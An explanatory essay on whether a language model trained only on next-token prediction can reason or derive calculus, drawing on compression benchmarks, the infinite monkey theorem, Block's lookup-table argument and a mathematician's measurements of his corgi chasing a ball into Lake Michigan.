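# Can a model trained only to reproduce text learn to reason, for example to derive calculus?

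## Reproducing, predicting and understanding text

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers train it on a very large collection of writing, repeatedly adjusting it to give a higher probability to whatever comes next. This basic training includes no lessons in grammar or arithmetic except those in the writing itself. Yet models trained this way write essays, answer examination questions and work through calculus problems, and researchers disagree about how to interpret this.

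Some hold that a program trained to reproduce text can only repeat what its sources contained, so it might recite calculus but could never have derived it from earlier mathematics. Others reply that predicting text very well requires working out what the text is about, and that reasoning is one way to do so. Calculus is a good test case because mathematicians had much of the geometry and algebra for it before Newton and Leibniz turned these into a general method.

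People debating this often don't distinguish between whether an output is right, how the program produced it, and whether the program understands anything. These are separate questions, because a program may copy a right answer it has stored or reach a wrong one through a slip in a sound method.

### What "only reproduces text" can mean

"Reproducing text" can describe at least three different processes. A program might output random characters and occasionally produce a sentence by chance. It might copy stored passages. Or it might predict text that was not in its training data, such as the next word on a page written after the training ended.

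Language models work by prediction, but they also do some copying. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, grants that models can reproduce famous passages and boilerplate word for word, but holds that most of what they write recombines patterns from many sources. Such copying is usually called memorisation, a term that also covers storing answers without any procedure for new cases. How far a model goes beyond memorisation can be measured once it is clear what the training does.

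### Next-token prediction

Models read and write *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of a common scheme that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". Training on a text then goes like this:

1. The model takes the tokens so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, as a candidate for the next place.
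2. The training program checks which token actually comes next and reads off the probability *p* that the model gave it.
3. It charges the model a *loss* of −log₂ *p* bits.
4. It shifts the model's weights (the numbers, often billions of them, that fix its output) slightly in the direction that makes the loss smaller.
5. The same happens at every other position in the text, and then across the rest of the collection.

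If the model gave the true token a probability of 1/2, the loss is 1 bit. At 1/4 the loss is 2 bits, at 1/1024 it is 10, and at 1 it is zero. The loss on a passage is the sum of the losses on its tokens. Three tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 have a total loss of 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 bits, which is also −log₂ of 1/64, the probability of the three together. A model that has had only this training is called a *base model*.

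Bits are the natural unit because a model that predicts text can also be used to compress it. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang et al., 2023) explains that a coding scheme can give short codes to tokens to which the model assigns high probability, which makes the length of the coded text almost exactly equal to the total loss. In the 1990s, Schmidhuber and Heil had already trained a small network to predict the next character and used its predictions to compress text, as *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) recounts.

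Compression therefore gives a way to check how well base models predict writing they have not seen. *Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) collected 7,000 samples of newly published text in July 2026, including fiction, news, scientific papers and computer code, and measured how far 80 base models could compress them. A program that spread its probability evenly over all 256 values of a byte (about one character of English) would need 8 bits per byte. Google's Gemma-4-31B needed 9.17% of that on English fiction and 5.98% on mathematics papers, or roughly 0.73 and 0.48 bits per byte. A reader who gave the correct next character a 60% chance every time would need about as many bits as the model did on the fiction.

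Random typing would score far below these figures. Copying is harder to exclude, since Tan and colleagues concede that they cannot guarantee the texts were absent from every model's training data. But their results also cover Llama-2-13b, which Meta released in 2023, about three years before the test texts came out. It is very unlikely to have stored those texts, yet it reached 9.85% on the fiction and 7.07% on the mathematics. The results don't show how much of the success comes from short stock phrases and how much from anything deeper.

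In the same paper, models that compressed technical text better also scored higher on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. The rank correlation between compression rate and score was −0.88 across the 80 models (a lower compression rate is better, so −1 would mean that the two rankings matched perfectly). This is only weak evidence that better prediction causes better reasoning, because larger models tend to predict better anyway, and MMLU is an old public test whose questions may well be in the training data.

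No amount of training brings a model's loss on new text down to zero, because writers have choices that even a perfect predictor cannot foresee with certainty. The uncertainty that remains is called *entropy*. *Know Your Limits* (2025) argues that pushing a model's loss on its training text below the entropy of that text makes it worse at predicting anything else. A model can get below the entropy only by memorising what the writers happened to choose, which does not help it predict other text.

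The loss depends only on the probabilities a model assigns, not on how it computes them. Suppose a model is predicting the final exponent in a line from an exercise book, "the derivative of x⁷ is 7x⁶". A model that had learned only that some digit belongs there might spread its probability evenly over eight digits, for a loss of 3 bits. A model that applied the power rule would have almost no loss, and so would one that had memorised this line. Those two would differ on an exercise that nobody has printed before, such as the derivative of x⁴¹⁸³, where the rule still works but there is no memorised answer. Training therefore favours a general procedure wherever the text is more varied than a model can memorise. Whether training actually finds such a procedure is a separate, empirical question.

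The model also writes by predicting the next token. It computes the probabilities, and the software draws one token according to them, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called *temperature* adjusts the probabilities before each draw. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. With three candidates at 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, a temperature of 1/2 gives 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Near zero, the software almost always picks the most likely token. At temperature 1, it uses the model's probabilities unchanged. If they matched the training text exactly, the output would be *imitation* in the strict sense, text with the same statistics as the original. Lin warns against confusing what a model has learnt with a particular sample of its writing. The bland, careful prose that people associate with chatbots is due in large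 part to such settings and to later training.

Developers make current products by training base models further, in part on rewards (scoring the model's own attempts and reinforcing the successful ones), and connecting them to tools such as search engines and calculators. A product's abilities are therefore not evidence of what a model can learn from training on text alone.

### Restating, applying and deriving

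"Knowing calculus" covers several achievements, and they ask very different things of a program.

*Restating* calculus means producing its definitions and theorems, which a model could do by storing passages from the thousands of textbooks that contain them. *Applying* it means using a concept correctly on a case that is not in the training text, such as finding how fast the water level falls in an unusually shaped tank. *Deriving* it means starting from earlier mathematics, with no account of calculus, and arriving at the general rules for finding slopes and areas and the fact that these two operations undo each other.

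*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) describes two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP uses a table of past observations, while EQUATION uses the textbook law d = ½gt², which ignores air resistance. On one test LOOK-UP gets 83% right and EQUATION only 76%, because the table records falls through real air. But EQUATION can also make predictions for times that are not in the table, and LOOK-UP cannot. A test on familiar items can therefore rank the two programs wrongly if what matters is applying them to new cases.

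The example does not show that a model could derive calculus, because it does not explain where EQUATION got its formula. A model that has read calculus textbooks can apply calculus to a new tank, which would be a real ability, but no proof it writes can show that it could have discovered calculus unaided. Next-token prediction rewards correct answers to any calculus exercises in the training text. If the text contains no calculus, there is nothing to score a derivation against, so any ability to derive it would have to be a by-product of learning to predict the text that is there. A convincing case of application is therefore some evidence that a model could derive calculus, but a person could consistently accept that a model can apply calculus and doubt that it could derive it.

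### Two senses of "understand"

Much of the disagreement is about what "understand" means. Understanding something can mean being able to explain it, apply it to new cases and say what would change if the circumstances were different. It can also mean grasping it consciously, with the experience of seeing why it is so. Lin draws much the same distinction between functional and experiential understanding, and credits current models with a substantial amount of functional understanding in bounded domains but no experiential understanding.

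Tests provide evidence about understanding as an ability, but little about conscious understanding. Chen and colleagues point out that there is no widely accepted account of subjective experience or of how to measure it. A sceptic who says that a model doesn't understand, and means that it isn't conscious, has no particular reason to change their mind if it gets a high mark in a calculus exam.

Chen and colleagues also describe a view that understanding depends on what a system has inside it, such as a *world model*, an internal representation of the state or laws of what the text describes. On this view, a test score is only indirect evidence of understanding, since LOOK-UP and EQUATION can give identical answers over a limited range. The question is then how the program produced its output, which researchers can investigate by examining the program, without settling anything about consciousness.

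*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) attributes much of the dispute to such differences over criteria, more than to differences over evidence. That seems right but incomplete. People who agree to discuss only abilities still disagree about what models trained on text can do, and experiments can test those disagreements.

### The two camps

*The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) surveyed the field when its best-known models were GPT-3, LaMDA and PaLM. It cites a poll from the same year in which 51% of 480 language-processing researchers agreed, and 49% disagreed, that some model trained only on text, with enough data and computing power, "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the field as "deeply divided".

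Mitchell and Krakauer describe two opposing camps. The first holds that large language models (LLMs) understand language and can reason in a general way, though not yet as well as people. Its members point to the quality of the models' writing, to scores that equal or beat human ones on tests of comprehension and inference, and to steady improvement as models and training collections grow. The second camp holds that the models have learnt the form of language without its meaning, because they have no experience of the things that words refer to. For example, an LLM can use the word "tickle" but has never felt one. Members of this camp attribute the impression that LLMs understand to the *Eliza effect*, the human habit of seeing a mind in any machine that can converse a little, named after a 1960s chatbot that fooled people with very simple tricks.

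The sceptics' strongest experimental evidence at the time was of *shortcut learning*. A model called BERT had come close to human performance on a test in which it had to pick the statement that fitted an argument. Researchers then found that certain words in the statements, such as "not", were clues to the right choice. When they rewrote the test so that these clues no longer helped, BERT's score fell to roughly the level of guessing.

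That result clearly shows that a high score can come from something other than following an argument, though it concerns only one early model and one flawed test. It leads Mitchell and Krakauer to worry more broadly that, at the scale of the largest models, *any* test might contain statistical regularities, too subtle for people to notice, that allow near-perfect scores without humanlike understanding. If this worry were applied without limit, no evidence could count against the sceptical position, because sceptics could explain away every success in the same way. Mitchell and Krakauer seem aware of this problem. They leave open whether a large enough body of correlations might become functionally equivalent to human understanding, and whether it would then still make sense to call the correlations "spurious".

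Keller and Eisenmann dispute another sceptical argument, that a model that learns only to predict the next token cannot be doing anything as complicated as thinking. They reply that evolution's basic objectives, to stay alive and reproduce, are at least as simple, yet evolution has produced animals that defend territories and form social bonds. They also object to treating cognition as all or nothing, so that failure on one altered puzzle is taken to prove that the whole capacity is absent.

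The comparison with evolution shows that a simple objective doesn't have to produce simple processing, but not that any given model has developed complicated processing. To determine whether one has, researchers have to change the tests so that shortcuts would fail, or examine the model's internal computations.

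## The monkey at the typewriter

The *infinite monkey theorem* is the best-known illustration of how chance can produce correct text without understanding. If a monkey hits the keys of a typewriter at random forever, then with probability 1 it will eventually type any given text, such as *Hamlet* or a calculus textbook. Some writers have compared AI systems to this monkey.

### Where the monkeys come from

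In *La mécanique statique et l'irréversibilité*, an article on the physics of large collections of particles, the French mathematician Borel (1913) imagined a million monkeys typing at random for ten hours a day and producing, within a year, exact copies of the books in the world's richest libraries. His point was that the statistical laws of physics allow exceptions in principle, but that an exception is even less likely than the monkeys' success. Eddington (1928), in *The nature of the physical world*, made a similar comparison for English readers, with an army of monkeys and the books in the British Museum. *The Twilight Of Science* quotes the passage, in which Eddington says the monkeys are more likely to succeed than the molecules of a gas are to all drift back into one half of their container.

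Many people credit the image to the Victorian biologist Thomas Henry Huxley. The American National Center for Science Education traces this attribution to the astronomer James Jeans, who wrote in 1930 that he thought it was Huxley who had spoken of six monkeys. Some add that Huxley used the image in 1860, in his debate on evolution with the Bishop of Oxford, but typewriters were not yet on sale. Plus Magazine dates Borel's monkeys to 1909 instead of 1913, and both dates are after Huxley's death in 1895.

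The idea is much older than the image of the monkeys. Cicero doubted that letters thrown on the ground could form even one line of verse. Swift's *Gulliver's Travels* (1726) has a machine that shuffles words so that an ignorant person can write books on philosophy, law or mathematics.

### The arithmetic of repeated tries

Suppose that one try succeeds with probability *p*, and so fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the tries are independent, the chance that *k* of them all fail is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *k* times. The chance of at least one success is therefore

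1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

As long as *p* is above zero, this approaches 1 as *k* grows. To get the theorem, cut the monkey's endless output into blocks as long as the chosen text and treat each block as one try. For a text of *n* characters on a keyboard with 27 equally likely keys, *p* is 1/27ⁿ, which may be tiny but is never zero. (Probability 1 is not quite the same as certainty. The monkey could type nothing but *g* forever, but the probability of that is zero.)

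The formula also shows that a success becomes likely after about 1/*p* tries. If *p* is 1/1000, 1,000 tries have about a 63% chance of at least one success, and 3,000 tries have about a 95% chance.

Researchers use the same quantity to test language models. *Pass@k* is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If the model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, and the expected pass@k is the average of these chances over all the problems in the test. For example, a model that solves one problem on 50% of its attempts and another on 1% has an expected pass@1 of 25.5% on a test of those two problems. With 100 attempts it is practically certain to solve the first and has a 63% chance of solving the second, so its expected pass@100 is about 82%. Using the average of 25.5% as *p* in the formula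 would wrongly give almost 100%.

The attempts also have to differ from each other. At a temperature near zero, a model gives nearly the same answer every time, so a hundred attempts are little more useful than one. But a high pass@k may come from guessing alone. A program that picks at random among four options will be right at least once in ten attempts 94% of the time. This matters when researchers use pass@k to compare base models with models trained on rewards.

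### One sentence of calculus

The sentence "the derivative of x squared is two x" has 36 characters, counting spaces. On a keyboard with 26 letters and a space bar, the chance of typing it at random on one try is 1 in 27³⁶, or about 1 in 3 × 10⁵¹.

A model with an average loss of 1 bit per character would have a total loss of about 36 bits on the sentence, because losses add across characters. Its chance of producing the sentence would be 1 in 2³⁶, or about 1 in 7 × 10¹⁰. This chance depends exponentially on the loss, so modest improvements in prediction increase it greatly. At 0.48 bits per character, roughly what Tan and colleagues measured for Gemma-4-31B on mathematics papers, the chance would be about 1 in 160,000.

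Kontoyiannis (2025), in *Shakespeare, Entropy and Educated Monkeys*, makes this calculation for an "educated monkey", which types at random but produces only statistically typical English. If English has an entropy of *h* bits per character, there are about 2 to the power *hn* typical texts of *n* characters, all roughly equally likely, so the educated monkey needs about that many keystrokes to type a particular one. Kontoyiannis takes *h* to be 0.863, an estimate other researchers obtained with the language model Mistral 7B, and assumes both monkeys type 52 words a minute without a break. The times below are his, except the one for the derivative, which was calculated by the same method.

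| Text | Monkey typing at random | Educated monkey |
|---|---|---|
| I'll be back | 41 million years | 2.8 minutes |
| To be or not to be | 4.2 × 10¹⁷ years | 3 hours 4 minutes |
| the derivative of x squared is two x | 2.5 × 10⁴³ years | 16 years |
| Better three hours too soon than a minute too late | 2.7 × 10⁶³ years | 73,000 years |
| All of *Hamlet* | 1 followed by 232,784 zeros, in years | 1 followed by 42,277 zeros, in years |

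The times for short phrases are very rough because the method uses only length. It gives "me we" (Muhammad Ali's two-word poem) a wait of 4.6 seconds, or about 20 keystrokes, but ordinary English doesn't contain "me we" every 20 characters. An average loss describes long passages, and a model that starts from a blank page usually has a higher loss on the first few words because it has no earlier text to predict them from.

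A prompt has the opposite effect. After "the derivative of x squared is", the answer "two x" takes only six characters, counting the spaces before "two" and "x". Random typing would get them right about once in 390 million tries. At 1 bit per character, the chance is 1 in 64, and a model that had read some textbooks would probably do far better, since few other continuations are nearly as common.

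The whole gain over random typing comes from regularities that the model learned from text, some about spelling and grammar and some about calculus. The false sentence "the derivative of x squared is six x" also has 36 characters, so the random monkey types it as often as the true one. A model trained on ordinary mathematical writing gives the true sentence a much higher probability, because people who already knew calculus wrote its training text. If that text had consistently contained the false version, and nothing that conflicted with it, the model would have learned to give the false version the higher probability. The increase from 1 in 10⁵¹ to 1 in 10¹⁰ is therefore no evidence that a model could have found the rule by itself.

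Simple letter statistics aren't enough to reproduce Shakespeare. In 1979 William Bennett, a physicist at Yale, ran programs that picked letters with probabilities matched to English, and to Shakespeare in particular. The closest he got to "To be or not to be, that is the question" began "TO DEA NOW NAT TO BE WILL". Hugh Petrie, writing about the evolution of ideas, argued that a monkey with a real chance of producing a Shakespeare play would need a typewriter with whole Elizabethan sentences and beliefs on its keys. Petrie's version is closer to a language model than the original image is, and it shows how much of the work other people have already done.

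### Real monkeys and a finite universe

Staff and students from the University of Plymouth left a keyboard with six macaques at Paignton Zoo from 1 May to 22 June 2002, according to Scientific American's *The Mathematical Case for Monkeys Producing Shakespeare*. Accounts often date this to 2003, when newspapers reported it. The result was a short book, *Notes Towards the Complete Works of Shakespeare* (Elmo, Gum and colleagues, 2002), which names the macaques as its authors. They typed about five pages, mostly the letter *s*, with long runs of *g*, *q* and *a*. The lead male hit the keyboard with a stone, and others urinated on it.

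The project was more performance art than experiment, but Mike Phillips, who directed the institute behind it, rightly concluded that monkeys "are not random generators". Their text is far more predictable than English, because the letter after an *s* is nearly always another *s*. A model could predict those five pages with very low loss. But the regularities in the macaques' typing were not those of English, so they didn't bring the macaques any closer to writing Shakespeare.

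*A numerical evaluation of the Finite Monkeys Theorem* (Woodcock and Falletta, 2024) estimates what ideal random typists could produce before the end of the universe. It assumes 200,000 chimpanzees, about the present population, each pressing one of 30 keys at random every second for 10¹⁰⁰ years. A text of *n* characters then takes about 30ⁿ keystrokes on average. One chimpanzee has roughly a 5% chance of typing "Bananas" in a working life of 30 years. It has almost no chance of typing "I chimp, therefore I am", but the whole population is practically certain to type it eventually. The chance that the population ever types the children's book *Curious George*, which has some 1,800 words, is a decimal with about 15,000 zeros before the first nonzero digit. For the complete works of Shakespeare, there are more than 7 million zeros.

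Woodcock and Falletta conclude that the infinite theorem is misleading in a finite universe, and that chimpanzees will almost certainly never type any but the most trivial phrases. The second claim is a little strong on their own figures, because the population makes about 6 × 10¹¹² keystrokes in the time available, enough to make a text of up to about 76 characters likely. The sentence about the derivative would turn up after about 2 × 10⁴⁰ years, but a proof of it long enough to be useful would not turn up in the time available.

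A proof can be written in many ways, so it is fairer to count every correct version than to demand one exact text, but the monkey's chances are still negligible. By Kontoyiannis's estimate, there are about 10⁵²⁰ typical English texts of 2,000 characters, out of about 10²⁸⁶³ possible strings, so a random page would be ordinary English *of any kind* about once in 10²³⁴³ tries. Nearly every page a language model writes is already ordinary English. Its success depends on how many of its pages about a problem are correct, which the monkey calculations don't measure.

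### What follows about language models

The theorem does show that a correct proof is not enough to establish that its producer understands it, because random typing can produce one without any understanding. The absurdly long wait does not affect this argument.

Luck is a very poor explanation of what models write, though. Random typing has a 1 in 3 × 10⁵¹ chance of producing the sentence about the derivative on the first try, so if a system does produce it, practically any other explanation is better. But the correct answer may not help at all in determining whether the system recalled a stored sentence or applied a rule for derivatives.

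The monkey's keystrokes don't depend on the question. Its chance of typing "two x" is the same whether someone asks for the derivative of x squared or of x cubed. A model's answer does depend on the question, so a tester can change the question and see whether the answer changes in the right way.

The blogger finisky, in *LLMs Are the Monkeys That Finally Typed Shakespeare*, accepts much of this and describes language models as monkeys "that are no longer random". On this account, a model completes "To be or not to" with "be" because the pattern is so common, not because it understands Hamlet. That is very likely right for such a famous line, but the comparison can no longer support a general conclusion that models don't understand. We could tell that the monkey understood nothing because its keystrokes had no connection with each other or with any subject. Without that assumption, anyone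 who denies that models understand needs a separate argument about what they have learned.

In Mind Matters' *Why can't monkeys typing forever produce Shakespeare?*, the network engineer Russ White argues that communication requires an intention to communicate, along with a vocabulary and grammar that people have agreed on beforehand. He concludes that AI cannot produce the works of Shakespeare. This is wrong if "the works" means the letters on the page, because the theorem guarantees that endless random typing will produce them. It is more plausible as a claim about what counts as communicating, which philosophers have long disagreed about. R. G. Collingwood held in 1938 that art cannot come about by accident, even if the accidental text matches a real work letter for letter. Nelson Goodman held that the accidental text would be the same text as the original and open to the same interpretations.

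This dispute affects mathematics less than literature. If the monkey typed a valid proof, a reader could check it line by line and would then have good reason to believe the theorem, regardless of what had produced the proof.

### Adding a checker

In a 1939 essay, Jorge Luis Borges imagined a library that contains everything random typing could produce. It would include a proof of Fermat's last theorem, but millions of pages of nonsense for every sensible line, so it would be useless without some way to recognise the proof.

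Repeated attempts are useful when a person or program can pick out the correct outputs. Suppose a model solves a problem on 1% of its attempts. With 500 independent attempts and a reliable checker, the chance of getting a correct answer is more than 99%. A checker would not help the monkey in practice, because the monkey would take something like 10⁴³ years to type anything the checker could accept.

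A checker that gives credit for partial success can shorten the search. The biologist Richard Dawkins demonstrated this with the line "METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL", which random typing would hit about once in 10⁴⁰ tries. His program started from random letters, made copies with occasional errors, kept the copy closest to the line and repeated the process. It produced the line in about 40 rounds. But the program compared every copy with the finished line, and Dawkins acknowledged that evolution has no such target. A proof checker, by contrast, only tests whether each step follows from earlier ones, so a search that relies on it can find a proof that nobody knew. Training on rewards raises *p* itself by reinforcing successful attempts.

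The significance of such a success depends on what the checker examines. Many lucky guesses will pass a checker that looks only at the final answer to a multiple-choice question, but hardly any will pass one that examines every line of a long proof. Success with a checker also doesn't show that the model could have told its right answers from its wrong ones, because the checker does that for it. Still, a 1% success rate at writing long proofs would be far better than chance, and something in the model would have to account for it.

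### Block's lookup table

Storage is a more serious rival to understanding than luck. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now usually called *Blockhead*, that converses exactly like an adult human. A large and clever team has spent a very long time writing a good response to everything a questioner might type, and the machine simply looks the responses up. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, report a consensus among philosophers that such a machine would not be intelligent. Block drew the more general conclusion that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour. (John Searle's Chinese room makes a related point about following rules.)

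One reply is that nobody could build the table. Alan Turing's test of machine intelligence allowed for five minutes of questioning. At 52 words a minute, that is about 1,300 characters, and by Kontoyiannis's formula there are some 10³³⁸ typical English texts of that length. If the questioner types only half of the text, the table still needs about 10¹⁶⁹ entries. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ protons, so even a table with one entry on every proton could only cover questions of up to about 300 characters.

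This doesn't refute Block's conceptual point, because a machine doesn't have to be possible to show that behaviour and intelligence are different things. But the reply does rule out that any real machine handles open-ended conversation just by looking up responses in a table. The largest version of Llama 2, Millière and Buckner's example, has 70 billion weights. That is too few to hold a separate entry for every conversation it might have, so it must compute many of its responses in some other way.

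However, a lookup table is easy to build for a test with a fixed list of questions. An answer key that a student finds online is one example. Millière and Buckner point out that neural networks can memorise millions of randomly assigned labels, which follow no principle to learn, and that GPT-4's training text probably included a large part of the internet. They propose treating Blockhead as the null hypothesis, the explanation to assume until evidence rules it out. They think it fails because models recombine patterns into new text, as Lin also holds. But recombining can mean anything from changing one number in a memorised solution to choosing a suitable method for an unfamiliar problem.

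## The dog and calculus

Dogs appear in two arguments about calculus. One is that exposure to text can't be enough to teach calculus, because a dog can spend years among calculus books without learning any. The other is that success at a task can't prove understanding of the theory behind it, because a dog chasing a ball takes almost exactly the optimal path, as calculated with calculus, although it knows no mathematics.

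### A dog in a library

If someone showed a dog every page of the thousand calculus textbooks that a language model was trained on, the dog still couldn't find the derivative of x². This doesn't show that text alone can't teach a model calculus.

Training makes a language model better at predicting text, but a dog shown calculus books never gets better at that. Looking at pages gives the dog no feedback, and feedback wouldn't help much. If a patient dog had 27 pedals, one for each letter and one for the space, and got a treat whenever it pressed the one for the next character, it might learn to press the space every time. The space is the most common character in English, so the dog would be right about one time in six, but it would still predict text far worse than a language model does. Because the dog never learns to predict text well, its failure to learn calculus is no evidence about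 what a good predictor of calculus books would have learned.

Computer programs can fail in the same way. A program that only counts how often each letter follows another could process all thousand textbooks and learn that the letter after *q* is usually *u*. It would learn nothing about slopes, because it can store only counts of letter pairs. A more capable program could learn much more from the same textbooks.

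Feuerbacher and Rosales-Ruiz (2017), in *Can Dogs Learn Concepts the Same Way We Do?*, cite evidence that dogs can learn labels for hundreds of objects. Dogs also have some sense of quantity. The ratio between two amounts predicts which one a dog will prefer, according to the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *How do dogs quantify things?* (2025). But the philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck asks why dogs, which are surrounded by human language, don't use the information in words as people do. One prominent view, discussed in Clatterbuck's *Dennett's Canon and Major Cognitive Transitions* (2018), is that other animals can attach words to things but can't represent certain abstract relations. If that is right, calculus would be especially hard for a dog to learn, because it is about how one changing quantity depends on another.

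The library argument concerns what dogs bring to the text, so it shows that exposure to text is not enough for some learners. To conclude that it is not enough for any learner, we would need a reason to think that all learners have the dog's limitations. Human students don't show that text alone is enough, because they come to their textbooks with years of experience of moving objects, and usually have a teacher. Evidence of a limit on learning from text would have to come from a learner that predicts calculus books very well, including exercises it has never seen, and still lacks something that no amount of text could supply.

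### Elvis and the tennis ball

*My Dog Can Do Calculus, a thought related to AI* (2026) retells a social media thread by a mathematics professor who had been playing fetch with a dog. The dog knew precisely where the ball would land. Calculus describes the ball's path, so the professor reasoned that the dog must somehow be doing calculus. The post rejects this, because balls fly and dogs chase them whether or not anybody knows the mathematics. If predicting where a ball would land required knowing calculus, nobody could have done it during the 2,000 years from Euclid to Newton. The post mentions AI only in its title.

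Timothy Pennings, a mathematician at Hope College in Michigan, measured a similar case with his Welsh corgi, Elvis. *Do Dogs Know Calculus?* (Pennings, 2003) describes how he stood at the water's edge and threw a tennis ball into Lake Michigan at an angle to the shore. Elvis could swim the whole way, or run along the beach until he was level with the ball and then swim straight out. Usually he ran part of the way and then swam diagonally to the ball.

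Let *x* be the ball's distance from the shore, and let C be the point on the shore nearest to the ball. Elvis starts *z* metres from C and enters the water *y* metres before reaching it. If he runs at speed *r* and swims at speed *s*, his total time is

T(y) = (z − y)/r + √(x² + y²)/s

The first term is the time on the beach and the second is the time in the water. Entering the water slightly earlier (increasing *y*) saves running time at a rate of 1/r seconds per metre, but it adds swimming time at a rate of y/(s√(x² + y²)). The quickest path is the one where these two rates are equal, which is where the derivative of T is zero:

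y/√(x² + y²) = s/r

Squaring both sides and solving for *y* gives

y = x / (√(r/s + 1) √(r/s − 1))

The second derivative of T is positive, so this is a minimum. The starting distance *z* has dropped out, so the best entry point is the same however far along the beach Elvis starts, provided he starts further away than *y*. The best *y* is proportional to *x*. If he swam faster than he ran, the formula would have no solution, and he should swim the whole way.

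Pennings and a friend timed Elvis over five runs of 20 metres and five swims of 10 metres. They averaged the three fastest of each and got 6.40 metres per second for running and 0.910 for swimming. This makes r/s about 7.03, and the formula becomes y = 0.144x. For a ball 10 metres out, Elvis should enter the water 1.44 metres before C.

To test this, Pennings fixed a tape measure to the beach at C, about 15 metres from where he threw the ball. He ran after Elvis, stuck a screwdriver in the sand where the dog went in, grabbed the end of the tape and raced him to the ball. He took 35 measurements in three hours. He left out throws that landed too far to one side and the couple of times Elvis jumped straight in and swam the whole way.

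### How close Elvis came

Pennings compared the points with the predicted line by eye and thought they agreed well, apart from four outliers. He did no statistical analysis, but he published all 35 pairs of distances. The ratio of *y* to *x* ranges from 0.11 to 0.25 and averages 0.167, and on 23 of the 35 throws Elvis entered the water earlier than the formula predicts. His average *y* was 1.0 metre for balls less than 8 metres out and 2.8 metres for balls more than 14 metres out, so he was adjusting to the distance of the ball rather than turning at a fixed distance from C. But *z* was always about 15 metres, so we can't tell from the data whether his choice depended on where he started.

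Elvis's errors add almost no time. With a ball 10 metres out and C 15 metres along the beach, the best path takes 13.22 seconds at the measured speeds. Entering the water at his average ratio adds about three thousandths of a second. Running all the way to C before swimming adds only about a tenth of a second, while swimming from the start would take nearly 20 seconds in total. Elvis could easily have learned from experience that swimming the whole way is slow, but it is much harder to see how he could have found the best entry point by noticing which routes were fastest.

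When Hope College announced the study, it claimed that you can get an old dog "to solve a calculus problem". Pennings wrote that Elvis doesn't know calculus. He compared the dog to soap bubbles, which minimise their surface area without calculating anything, and suggested that natural selection might favour animals with slightly better judgement. Natural selection may explain why dogs are good at chasing things, but not what Elvis was responding to when he turned into the water.

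Mathematicians can find the quickest path by more than one method. Neatorama's *Dogs and/or Calculus* (2016) lists a series of follow-up papers and quotes the abstract of one that finds the path using only algebra.

### Comparing speeds from moment to moment

Perruchet and Gallego (2006) proposed a simpler explanation, based on watching a Labrador called Salsa at a lake near Nîmes. They suggested that at each moment the dog does whatever brings it closer to the ball fastest, without planning a route.

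While the dog is running towards C, its distance from the ball shrinks at a rate of

r × y/√(x² + y²)

where *y* is now its current distance from C. This *closing speed* falls as the dog approaches C, because it is running less and less in the direction of the ball. Whenever it enters the water and heads straight for the ball, its closing speed is simply its swimming speed *s*. It should therefore switch when the two are equal, which again gives y/√(x² + y²) = s/r. This is the same equation as before, so the dog enters the water at the same point.

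When the ball is 10 metres out, Elvis running along the beach closes on it at 5.3 metres per second when he is 15 metres from C, 1.26 at 2 metres and 0.64 at 1 metre. His closing speed equals his swimming speed of 0.91 metres per second when he is 1.44 metres from C. Turning at 1 metre instead of 2 hardly changes the total time, but the closing speed halves over that distance, so the closing speed is a far more useful signal for choosing when to turn.

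The teaching note *Dog Calculus is Really Economics* compares the dog to a student who should change jobs as soon as the other job pays more. It also points out that it is unsurprising that *z* is irrelevant, because the dog only compares two speeds at its present position. Futility Closet (2018) compares Elvis's behaviour to a similarly simple rule for catching a ball, which includes running towards the ball if it is falling.

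Science News' *Calculating Dogs* notes that to follow Perruchet and Gallego's rule, the dog has to judge its closing speed accurately and, before it enters the water, know roughly how fast it swims. Perruchet and Gallego argue that dogs and other animals can detect motion well enough for this. Their explanation is more plausible than one in which the dog compares whole routes, but more throws from the shore can't confirm it, because both explanations give the same *y* for every combination of *x*, *r* and *s*.

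### Throws from the water

The two explanations disagree when Elvis starts in the water. Suppose he and the ball are the same distance from the shore. If he always maximises his closing speed, he will swim straight to the ball, because no other direction brings him closer as quickly. If he is looking for the quickest route and the ball is far enough away, he should swim to the beach, run along it and swim back out.

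Pennings tried this with a stick while standing in the water 10 to 12 feet from the shore, with Elvis beside him. Elvis swam in to the beach, ran along it and dived back in. Pennings told Science News that Elvis seemed to have chosen the whole route at the outset. This is only one anecdote, but a dog following the moment-to-moment rule would not move away from the stick to reach it sooner.

Minton and Pennings (2007), in *Do Dogs Know Bifurcations?*, turned this into an experiment. (A *bifurcation* here is a point where the best strategy changes from one kind of route to another.) If the ball is *z* metres along and both it and the dog are *x* metres from the shore, swimming straight takes z/s seconds. The best route by way of the beach has two equal diagonal swims, each like the one in the original problem, and takes

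z/r + 2x√(r² − s²)/(rs)

Setting the two times equal gives the distance at which the dog should change its strategy:

z = 2x√((r + s)/(r − s))

*Optimal Fetching* (2007) reports that Elvis ran at about 6.39 metres per second in the time trials but at only 3.02 when he later chased the ball, and that he swam at 0.73. With the slower running speed, the formula gives z = 2.56x, or 10.24 metres when the dog and the ball are both 4 metres from the shore. In nine trials, Elvis swam straight to the ball on the shorter throws and used the beach on the longer ones, but he changed over between 14 and 15 metres, so he chose the slower route three times. Minton and Pennings concluded that he knows bifurcations "qualitatively, but not quantitatively".

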